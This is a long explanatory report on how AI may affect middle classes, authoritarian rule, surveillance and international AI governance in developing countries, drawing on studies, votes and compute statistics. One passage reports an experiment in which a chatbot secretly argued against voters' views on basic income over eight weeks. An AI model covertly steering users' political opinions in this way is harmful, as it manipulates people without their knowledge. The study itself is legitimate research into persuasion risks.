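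### Which countries are most exposed

Countries that already sell office work abroad are most at risk, because AI is advancing fastest at the work they export. The risk is greater still for those with few other good jobs. The World Bank singles out parts of the Middle East and North Africa, where Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have set themselves up as regional exporters of services. Youth unemployment exceeds 25 to 30% in some of the region's countries and is concentrated among the educated.

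| Position on the ladder | Examples | What AI changes | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports office work | Egypt, India, Jordan, Morocco, Philippines | Existing jobs and the next generation's | Fewer advertisements for exposed jobs in India; mixed results on outsourcing |
| Hopes to export office work | Kenya, Rwanda | Jobs not yet created | Forecasts |
| Relies on cheap factory labor | Bangladesh, Ethiopia | Later, if robots become cheap enough | Forecasts |
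| Makes hardware for AI | Malaysia, Mexico, Thailand, Vietnam | New factory and engineering jobs | Rising exports |

The last row shows that some countries can still climb the ladder. Goods used to build or run AI made up nearly 17% of world trade by the end of 2025, up from about 13% in 2023, and low- and middle-income countries supplied about a third of them. Malaysia spent decades assembling chips and now designs some. In 2025, SkyeChip launched the country's first locally designed advanced chip. South Korea followed the same sequence, but only a few countries can do so at once.

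Among authoritarian countries, Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Rwanda could lose to AI the private office jobs that would have created a middle class independent of the state, while China and Vietnam are gaining factory work from it. AI might therefore slow the growth of the middle class in Egypt and speed it up in Vietnam, a difference that a world total would hide.

The evidence that AI is reducing entry into some white-collar occupations is fairly good, since studies of India, South Asia and China have similar findings. The evidence that it is blocking industrialization is weak, and Rodrik's trend began long before AI could have caused it. If the middle class as a whole stopped growing, that would also take years to detect, because poor countries run household surveys infrequently.

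## Does AI help authoritarian rulers more than their opponents?

AI could keep countries authoritarian even if their middle classes kept growing. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, a middle class reduces what democracy costs the rich, but AI surveillance could also reduce what repression costs them. For instance, AI could cut the cost of repression in the earlier example from 10% of a rich person's income to 5% without changing anyone's job or pay.

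| Country | Rich person's loss under democracy | Choice if repression costs 10% | Choice if it costs 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rich hold 50% of income, with no middle class | 19% | Repression | Repression |
| The rich hold 40% | 13% | Repression | Repression |
| The rich hold 30% | 8% | Democracy | Repression |
| The rich hold 50%, but middle-class voters decide elections | 8% | Democracy | Repression |

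A richer or larger middle class was enough to bring democracy to two of these countries at the old cost, but it is not enough in either at the new cost. The rich would now concede only once their share of income had fallen to about 24%, instead of 34%.

AI could also help the opposition. If it made protesters so much better at organizing that repression cost 15%, even the country where the rich hold 40% would become a democracy.

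### What rulers don't know

People who fear punishment hide their opinions, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. As a result, a ruler cannot easily tell contented citizens from frightened ones. Harsher punishment makes the problem worse because more people pretend to be content. Local officials also make it worse when they report calm to protect their careers.

Better information about who a ruler's opponents are could make repression cheaper and leave ordinary people poorer. Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of a million might organize a revolt. A ruler who cannot identify them might pay everyone $20 a year to stay content, which would cost $20 million a year. If surveillance could identify the 1,000, the ruler could stop the payments and watch each of them for $5,000 a year, which would cost $5 million a year.

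*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the money and labor that mass surveillance requires, and that democracies can adopt such practices too. China has gone furthest. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) reports that the country has 700 million cameras, one for every two citizens. Police can use DeepSeek's language models to search hundreds of thousands of cameras for, say, a person in a green hoodie. Two regional systems that share data between provinces cover about 283 million people, a fifth of the population. National leaders can watch events there without waiting for reports that local officials have softened.

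AI could also make punishment more precise. Weber describes how software agents might cancel a dissident's travel bookings but still let them buy food. This would provoke less sympathy than an arrest, and neighbors might not notice it.

Weber also sees a risk to the central government. Beijing has long tolerated complaints about local officials, which deflect anger from national leaders. If people believe national leaders can see everything, they may blame those leaders for whatever goes wrong.

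### Fear spoils the data

Repression may also make AI less effective at censorship. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. A censorship system learns to recognize criticism from examples, and people who are afraid to criticize provide few. The political scientist Molly Roberts, interviewed by Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, explained that this matters most in a crisis, when people suddenly say things they had kept to themselves, which are missing from the system's training data.

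Yang doubts that more computing power or more data would solve the problem. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), which summarizes an earlier draft, calls the underlying conflict a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". Data from freer countries might help. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that censors could train their models on posts from X and Facebook, though people there write differently from people who are avoiding a censor. The newest language models may have less of this problem because they learn from much of the world's internet, including plenty of political criticism, but they would still have to keep up with new puns and code words.

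*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a different difficulty, which is that real opponents are rare. A system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are threats, would find nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The government could ignore the alerts, which would waste the system, or pursue them, which would overload the police and anger the public. If it raised the threshold for an alert, it would miss real opponents.

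Better AI can make this trade-off much less severe, even if it cannot remove it, as Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude. At 99.99% accuracy, the same scan would flag about 100 innocent people, few enough for officers to check by hand. Even a list of 10,000 names is a hundred times shorter than a list of everyone. Their argument therefore depends on accuracy staying well below 99.99%, which is plausible if people change their behavior as soon as they learn what the system looks for.

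During the COVID-19 pandemic, China used a health code that marked each person green, yellow or red and controlled where they could go. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them from traveling to a protest. Anger at such controls contributed to the "White Paper" protests that November, when people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper. The government lifted most restrictions on December 7, then detained or pressured some of the protesters.

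AI surveillance works better when the police already have a suspect. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that it can identify and follow known individuals, but doubt that it can pick out future opponents among millions of strangers. Graduates who turned against a government because AI had closed off office careers would mostly have no record of dissent, so they would be hard to identify in advance. China's government faced a mild version of this problem in 2024, when tens of thousands of students in Henan began cycling overnight to the city of Kaifeng. Weber reports that the authorities were shocked even though they had been able to monitor the rides for weeks.

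### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best direct evidence that AI helps an authoritarian government is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which combines data on Chinese AI companies, government contracts and local unrest since the early 2010s. After unrest, local governments bought more facial-recognition AI, and the purchases reduced later unrest.

The companies that won contracts also benefited. They went on to develop more products for both government and commercial customers, and became more likely to export. Companies without contracts suffered no detectable harm. Spending on repression can therefore support innovation, contrary to the hope that an authoritarian government must choose between controlling its people and leading in technology.

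Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) are more skeptical in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*. They note that the China Dissent Monitor, which records protests, has counted more of them as surveillance has grown. People still protest over unpaid wages, seized land and local corruption, though most of these protests do not seek to change the government. The rise in recorded protests does not contradict the findings of Beraja and colleagues, because cameras could reduce protest in the places that bought the most while grievances grew everywhere. The count might have risen faster without cameras, or part of the rise might come from better recording of protests.

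Watching people is only part of repression. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) argues that someone still has to carry out the arrest, and that person can stall, refuse or change sides. Weber cites the political scientist Minxin Pei, who thinks China's millions of informers, many of them unpaid, matter more than its cameras. Weber expects robots to take over some of this work, though Chinese police rules in 2025 let them identify suspicious behavior but not make arrests.

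AI surveillance did not prevent an uprising in Iran. The government had installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, yet Anastasopoulos and Lian report that millions of people protested across all 31 provinces in January 2026. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich choose between democracy and force during a revolt, when force is hardest to use. On the evidence so far, AI does more to prevent revolts than to make them easier to crush. The elite-choice example may therefore exaggerate how much AI changes that choice and miss that the rich would face it less often. Whether AI prevents revolts or helps crush them, authoritarian governments would last longer.

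### What opponents can do with AI

Activists can use the same technology. A few volunteers with an AI system can translate documents, edit video, search a leaked budget or write a legal complaint, work that used to take a staff. A citizen can ask a chatbot whether an official claim makes sense. Writers can also use AI to reword a banned text many times, so that censors have to recognize every version.

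Roberts and the political scientist Jennifer Pan told Truex in a joint interview that they do not think AI inherently favors either side. They recall that people called social media a "liberation technology" around the time of the Arab Spring, when protesters used it to organize. Governments later learned to use it too. Pan adds that nobody knows whether AI will make monitoring easier overall, because it also produces far more material to read.

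The opposition's advantage depends on whose AI it can use. Roberts points out that most people now get answers from a few models, much as they once got news from a few television channels. China blocks ChatGPT and requires its own companies to censor their chatbots. Pan was using DeepSeek to plan a visit to the Great Wall when the system erased the conversation, apparently because one section of the wall had a connection to Mao Zedong.

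A model that runs on someone's own laptop cannot be cut off in this way, and the police cannot read the conversation by watching the network. Democracy advocates disagree about such open models. According to *AI for Civil Society* (2024), a report from the National Endowment for Democracy, a US foundation, some welcome the spread of power while others fear that open models help people make deepfakes or launch cyberattacks. As of late 2026, the best open models come from Chinese companies. Some of their censorship is in the app and doesn't affect a downloaded model, but some may remain in the model itself.

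Foreign chatbots can repeat government propaganda too. Researchers writing for Good Authority found that Chinese state media was 41 times more common than Chinese-language Wikipedia in a typical set of training data. Adding more of this text to a model's training changed its answers. A Chinese citizen who gets around the blocks and asks an American model about politics may get part of the government's version.

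### Can AI change people's minds?

Rulers would need less surveillance if AI could persuade people to support them. AI is very persuasive in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with almost 7,000 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI system or a person. AI moved their opinions by about 13 points, compared with 5 for ordinary people and 8 for elite debaters, including world champions.

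AI's advantage came from speed and volume. AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. AI also raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers.

A government could use this ability on a scale that no human staff could match. But the people in these experiments had agreed to the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait until a subject is relevant. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose assistant. For some users, it secretly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group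 used an ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

| | Secret persuasion, eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Likely range | −2 to 4 | 17 to 25 |
| Shift on a broader scale of attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |

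Secret persuasion mostly failed because basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of users had seen an argument about it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics, but 40% had still seen no argument by the end. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would be about 0.06 standard deviations per person, a sixth of the effect of one open conversation.

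Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the threat to democracies, because no one has to debate a chatbot. That conclusion applies less well to authoritarian countries, where a government could make students or state employees take part. It could also block rival chatbots, whereas Pan notes that in a democratic election all the parties would compete for attention. But people forced to take part would have good reason to fake agreement, so the ruler would again not know what they thought.

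AI may help rulers more by hiding information than by arguing for their views. If people never learn about a strike in the next city, rulers do not need to convince them it was wrong. None of these experiments measured the effect of hiding information.

### AI and democracy across countries

The evidence above concerns single countries or small groups of people, but Chu, Chang and Lin (2025) looked for a pattern across the world. In *Why does AI hinder democratization?*, they found that advances in AI and in information and communication technology (ICT) had held back democracy in many countries over the previous ten years.

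Chu and colleagues explain this by "technology complementarity". Two things are complements when each makes the other more useful, as AI and data do. Governments and civil society groups can both use AI, but governments are more likely to have large administrative databases, such as tax, health and travel records. Chu and colleagues derive three hypotheses from this argument and test them statistically. They also prove, in a mathematical model, that if AI complements rulers more than civil society, progress in AI gives rulers better control in authoritarian countries and fragile democracies.

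Suppose that each side has a strength of 20 without AI, and that each unit of AI adds 10 to the government's strength but only 2 to the opposition's, because the government has more data. With one unit of AI each, the government leads by 30 to 22. With three units each, it leads by 50 to 26. Giving the opposition equal access to AI would therefore not be enough to close the gap.

The conclusion assumes that the side with more data gains more from AI. But the opposition can use AI to translate a leaflet or write a complaint without a government database. If each unit of AI added 12 to the opposition's strength, the opposition would gain from progress in AI. Chu and colleagues have good reason to think that governments have more data, but how much each side's use of AI depends on data will change as the technology does.

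The statistical evidence is also weaker than the theory, for three reasons:

- Politics affects technology. Beraja and colleagues found that unrest led Chinese officials to buy more AI, and a ruler who has already decided to suppress opponents may do the same. Less democracy could then cause more AI.
- Democracy declined in much of the world while AI and ICT advanced almost everywhere, so the two could move together without a causal link.
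- ICT includes phones and the internet. For most of the ten years, AI meant recognition and recommendation systems, so the results say little about chatbots or agents.

In *Artificial intelligence and democracy*, Chehoudi also found that countries with more AI development became less democratic, using data on 72 countries from 2010 to 2023. The study's country and year fixed effects deal with the second problem but not the first. The two studies cover many of the same years, so they are not fully independent.

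### Selling surveillance

Chu and colleagues expect fragile democracies to be at risk as well as dictatorships, and Carrozza and colleagues think the risk may be greater in the democracies. China spent decades building its surveillance system on top of neighborhood committees, local police and party officials, but other governments can now buy cameras, facial recognition and "safe city" software ready-made. Carrozza and colleagues list Myanmar's military rulers among the interested governments, along with Indonesia, the Philippines and Sri Lanka, which hold multiparty elections. Speakers at a NED event said China attracts buyers with low prices and promotes technical standards that normalize censorship and surveillance.

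It is less clear that buying the technology makes a country more authoritarian. Ünver and Ertan compared imports of AI and other high technology from China and the United States between 2010 and 2020 with political change in the importing countries. Their results cast doubt on the usual claim that Chinese exports have this effect. Governments that already want more control may just be more likely to buy the technology. Lian's argument about enforcement also applies, because a country that buys cameras does not get China's informers and police with them.

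The effects may still last, because a facial-recognition network is difficult and expensive to remove once a government has connected it to the national identity database. Even a democratic successor may inherit it. The Philippines is interested in this technology, and its call centers are among the employers most exposed to AI. Its government could therefore gain new means of control just as the country loses part of the middle class that does not depend on the state for a living.

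## Who makes the rules for advanced AI now

At the end of 2026, a handful of companies in the United States and China make most of the decisions about how to build advanced AI models, within limits set by their governments. A government that buys Chinese cameras or rents an American chatbot gets no say in those decisions. The European Union can attach conditions to selling AI in its market. International bodies study AI and recommend rules, but none of them can stop a company from building a model.

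### Where the compute is

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, leaving about 18% for everyone else. These estimates come from *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by the research group Epoch AI, and rest largely on customs records. Smuggling could make China's true share higher. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in chips equal to 660,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, by the end of 2025. That is about a third of China's total, which would then be about 2 million, or 12% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI (2026) counts worldwide, so smuggling would raise its share only slightly.

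Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Most AI compute probably does not go to the developers of frontier models. But the training of leading models is even more concentrated, and Poleg's charts of Epoch AI's data show that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train them.

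Researchers at the University of Oxford counted the countries where customers can rent AI chips from a cloud provider. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the total at 32. Deloitte puts it at 34, and says 24 of those have chips suitable for training models. More than 150 countries have virtually none, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. The count excludes private and military computers. South Africa is the only African country on the list, with four data centers, and iAfrica reports that foreign companies own all of them. The World Bank used a broader measure, the space that companies rent for their servers, and found that low-income countries have less than 0.1% of the world's capacity.

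Hosting a data center does not necessarily give a government control over it. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, argue that the countries hosting the new data centers will shape who controls AI and what values it contains. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 data center projects outside the United States and are more doubtful. American companies operate 48% of these projects, weighted by investment, so American law could reach the operators even though the data centers are abroad. A host government can still tax a data center or cut its power, but it cannot easily replace the company that runs it.

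### What the United States and China control

The US government has more power over chips than over models. Nvidia, an American company, supplies over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip. American export rules cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so Washington can decide who may buy them. Since 2022, it has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China and some other countries (Tavenner 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*).

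The restrictions change often, and some sales continue. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, a company that wants to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China must show that the sales will not reduce supplies for American customers. Epoch AI also reports that US rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips in other countries. When Washington tightened its rules on a weaker chip, Nvidia's official sales to China paused and Huawei became the country's main source of AI computing power. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The controls therefore seem to have slowed China without stopping its companies from making strong models.

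American law regulates the models themselves less. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither law requires government approval before a model is released. Since 2023, China has required companies to register chatbots and pass a security review before offering the chatbots to the public. The review deals largely with political content.

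China also has some power over the American chip industry. It produces most of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips, and began requiring export licenses for it in 2023. But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply.

### What the companies decide

Within these laws, developers choose what to build, how to test it, when to release it and who may use it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each written a safety policy that lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model with those abilities needs. Each company can change its own policy. A company's terms of use can also exclude a whole country, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's do with China.

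A developer gives up much of this control when it releases an open-weight model. Anyone with enough chips can then adapt the model or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the model back.

Britain's experience shows how much governments still depend on AI companies' cooperation. At the end of November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the risks of their research. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records that he asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Parliament could bind it by law. But *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement first.

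### What Europe can require

The EU has very little compute of its own. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that all the major AI data centers publicly reported in Europe have less combined computing power than one site Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana. But the EU is a rich market that AI companies want to sell to.

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, applies to any company that offers AI in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. As passed, the Act lets the European Commission fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer could avoid the rules by staying out of the EU market, so the EU has this power only while its market is worth more to developers than the cost of complying.

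A government in a poorer country could copy this approach, but a company would lose less by leaving.

### What the international bodies have done

| Body | Who takes part | Record by early December 2026 | Whom it can bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | Preliminary report, July 2026 | Nobody |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments, companies, academics, civil society | First meeting, July 2026 | Nobody |
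| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding countries | Founding agreement; China was first to ratify it | Countries that ratify the agreement |
| AI summits | Governments and companies that the host invites | Four since 2023 | Nobody |
| Manchester Compact | G20 members | A British proposal | Probably nobody, since G20 agreements are political |

The UN panel assesses research so that governments can work from the same evidence. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's central problem is that governments need evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. The panel therefore reports every year, whereas the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years over each assessment, which gives governments and scientists more time to check drafts (Council on Foreign Relations, *The UN's AI Panel Could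 Shape Global Governance*). The AI panel is also not fully independent of industry, because four of its 40 experts work mainly for large American technology companies.

Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) describes the Global Dialogue, a two-day forum in Geneva on how to regulate AI, which is changing faster than the rules. Countries with no AI industry can raise complaints there in front of AI companies, which they can rarely do elsewhere.

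China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. Caixin Global (2026) reports that it is an intergovernmental body outside the UN system, though the UN secretary-general attended the ceremony. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

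By November the organization had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026), a Xinhua report, quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman as saying the organization would focus on practical cooperation and on building up the abilities of developing countries. That sounds more like an aid and training agency than a regulator. China is the only member whose companies make frontier models, so its influence will probably come from what it offers the others.

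The AI summits have produced promises. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies pledged to publish safety policies and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration in Paris in 2025. India hosted the next summit in February 2026, the first in a developing country. Hosting let India choose AI's "impact" as the theme instead of safety, but gave it no power over the companies.

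Britain hopes to go further when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The Manchester Compact would have four parts:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

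The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which usually works by consensus, so either could block the plan. India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are members too. Most poorer countries are not, although the African Union has had a seat since 2023.

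### What developing countries can use

Developing countries have the most influence where each state has one vote. Their negotiating bloc includes about two thirds of the UN's members, and in February 2026 the General Assembly approved the scientific panel's members over American objections. But the bloc did not get everything it wanted. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for it and wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, says it asked for a larger part in nominating experts and a limited channel for governments to guide the panel. Rich countries strongly opposed any such channel, and the panel was set up to be independent of governments.

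A large market can change a company's behavior more quickly. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualized images of real women and children. X, the social network that hosts Grok, then restricted the feature, and both governments later restored access. Developing countries clearly helped change a rule here, though regulators in Britain and California were also investigating. The rule covered one feature of a finished product, which is much easier to change than how a company trains its models.

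Land and energy are less useful than they might seem. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy calculate that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, so companies care more about how soon they can get power than about its price. India ranks fifth in their model and would rise to second if it built a year faster. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026) compares 85 countries and finds that the cost of producing compute differs by only 12 to 20%, because chips cost about the same everywhere. Modest doubts about a country's laws, finances or politics can cancel the advantage of cheap electricity.

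The United Arab Emirates has done much better. An Emirati company agreed to avoid Chinese technology in return for Nvidia chips, according to a *New York Times* report cited in TechRepublic's *Global Divide*. In July 2026 the United States relaxed its chip restrictions on the UAE after the UAE gave support in the conflict with Iran, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The UAE could offer money, energy and military cooperation, all three at once. Few poor countries can make a similar bargain, although those that could host a military base or supply scarce minerals might try.

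Minerals have so far given the countries that mine them little influence over AI. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, suspended exports in 2025 and then set quotas to raise the price. Most cobalt goes into batteries, so AI companies were not the main buyers affected. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, studied 117 policy documents and found that governments tend to mention familiar topics such as language models and investment, but overlook materials, packaging and other services. Some governments may therefore have bargaining power they do not plan to use. Four of the 137 supply chain positions they identify are in Vietnam, including the assembly and testing of chips, but Vietnamese companies hold only one. A government can set conditions for a foreign-owned factory, but the owner may move it.

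Data and workers give countries another kind of power, mostly through national courts and laws. In 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Kenyan courts could hear cases against Meta brought by content moderators who worked for its contractors. A government can also refuse to export medical records or other data that a developer cannot collect from the web. Governments have much less control over public text, because companies have already copied it.

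A country can sometimes avoid needing permission by using an open model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of about 18 H100 chips. Many governments could afford that many chips, though serving millions of people would take far more. Running Kimi K3 themselves would let them avoid depending on an American or Chinese cloud service, but it would give them no say in what Moonshot builds next.

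The first binding international treaty on AI left most developing countries out. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, adopted it in May 2024 after talks among 57 countries, according to Daily Sabah's *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence*. It commits governments to protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used. JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) calls it a new international standard. A few developing countries, including Mexico and Peru, took part in the talks, but no African country did. Once the treaty is in force, a country that was not in the talks can join only if every existing party agrees to invite it.

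## What a less democratic world would change in AI governance

Authoritarian governments in poor countries already vote on AI at the United Nations and buy AI systems from abroad. Keeping more countries authoritarian for longer would change AI governance only if autocracies voted or bought differently from democracies. They do vote differently at the UN, but the difference is small in Africa, where most of the poorest countries are.

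### Counting votes in the General Assembly

V-Dem counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. These totals include places without a seat in the UN General Assembly, such as Taiwan, Kosovo and Hong Kong, and leave out many very small states. Of the Assembly's 193 members, Nord and colleagues class 87 as autocracies and 85 as democracies, and do not rate the other 21.

The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority for important questions, such as peace and security, and a simple majority for everything else. If all 193 members voted yes or no, two thirds would be 129 votes and a simple majority 97.

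| | Votes | Short of 97 | Short of 129 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 85 | 12 | 44 |
| Democracies and all unrated states | 106 | 0 | 23 |
| Autocracies | 87 | 10 | 42 |
| Autocracies and all unrated states | 108 | 0 | 21 |

In practice the thresholds are lower, because abstentions and absences don't count.

A middle-class stall would probably change few of these votes. Suppose it affected 40 autocracies and cut each one's chance of introducing competitive elections over twenty years by 18 percentage points. Treisman's estimates gave that figure for a 44% loss of income. About seven fewer countries would then hold competitive elections. V-Dem is unsure whether 20 UN members are democracies or autocracies, so a change of seven is smaller than the uncertainty in today's count of democracies.

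### The vote on cybercrime

The UN convention on cybercrime is a useful precedent for a global AI treaty because it also covers a technology that governments can use against their critics. According to the Atlantic Council's *The UN finally advances a convention on cybercrime*, Russia began pushing for it in 2017 because it opposed the Council of Europe's older cybercrime treaty. In 2019 Russia presented a resolution with China, North Korea, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Syria, Cambodia, Venezuela and Belarus, all of which V-Dem now classes as autocracies. The United States and most of Europe objected, but the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to start work on a treaty.

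The table groups countries' votes on the UN General Assembly's 2019 resolution *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* by each country's V-Dem regime type for 2025. A few countries have changed category since the vote, so the comparison is slightly imprecise.

| | Yes | No | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All autocracies (87) | 56 | 5 | 14 | 12 |
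| All democracies (85) | 17 | 47 | 16 | 5 |
| African autocracies (39) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| African democracies (15) | 8 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Latin American and Caribbean autocracies (6) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Latin American and Caribbean democracies (19) | 2 | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| Unrated states (21) | 6 | 8 | 3 | 4 |

Worldwide, 64% of autocracies and 20% of democracies voted yes. In Africa the figures were 59% and 53%, and Cabo Verde was the only African country to vote no. The five autocracies that voted no were Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Hungary and Ukraine, all of which belonged to the European Union or hoped to join it. A country's region and partners seem to have mattered at least as much as its regime. Latin America's democracies voted differently from its autocracies, but the region has only six autocracies, and only three of them, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela, voted yes.

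We can use these rates to estimate roughly what more democracies would have changed. If regime type accounted for the entire worldwide difference between the two groups, 21 autocracies would have had to become democracies to reverse the result. If the African difference is the better guide, turning all 39 African autocracies into democracies would have cut the majority of 19 by only about five.

New America's *Breaking Down the Vote on Russia's New Cybercrime Resolution at the UN* (2018), an analysis of an earlier vote, suggests that many countries vote with their usual group because they have too few diplomats to study each technology proposal. Brazil, India and Nigeria sided with Russia and China in that vote. Brazil then abstained in 2019, even though its V-Dem democracy scores were falling at the time.

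### From a vote to a treaty

Winning the vote did not give the sponsors control over the treaty's text. Russia wanted to negotiate in New York, where a majority could decide, while Western and Latin American governments wanted consensus in Vienna. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime reports that some opponents warned outvoted states would not sign, leaving the treaty with little practical relevance. The Assembly settled on consensus where possible and a two-thirds vote otherwise.

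In the last hours of the 2024 talks on the UN cybercrime convention, Iran repeatedly tried to delete human rights protections and failed, according to the digital rights group EFF. The news agency AFP reported that one attempt lost by 102 votes to 23, so most autocracies did not support it. The UN General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote that December (United Nations, *UN General Assembly adopts landmark convention on cybercrime*, 2024).

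The sponsors still got much of what they wanted. EFF notes that most of the convention's investigative powers are mandatory, while each state decides how to apply the safeguards. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports fears that governments will use the convention against dissidents and security researchers. An authoritarian majority could probably start talks on an AI treaty in the same way. It would then have to bargain with the countries that have frontier AI, because a treaty without the United States would cover little of the technology.

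### How states have voted on AI

United Nations votes on AI have so far divided the United States from most other countries more often than they have divided democracies from autocracies. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the countries that voted against three texts on weapons in December 2025, and its *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* lists those that voted against appointing the scientific panel's members in February 2026.

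| Subject | For, against, abstained | Democracies against | Autocracies against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | 167–5–5 | Israel, United States | Burundi, North Korea, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Israel, United States | Belarus, Burundi, North Korea, Russia |
| AI in nuclear command | 118–9–44 | Argentina, Britain, France, Israel, United States | Burundi, Central African Republic, North Korea, Russia |
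| Members of the scientific panel | 117–2–2 | Paraguay, United States | None |

The text demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems. Five of the nine states that opposed it are acknowledged nuclear powers, which explains their votes better than regime type does.

The exception is a text that Russia introduced in a General Assembly committee in November 2026. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that it passed by 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States objected. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua sponsored it with Russia, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, and V-Dem classes all five as autocracies. The full Assembly is due to vote on it in December. If the vote were the same and the rules required two thirds, the text would fall 12 votes short of the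 91 it needed.

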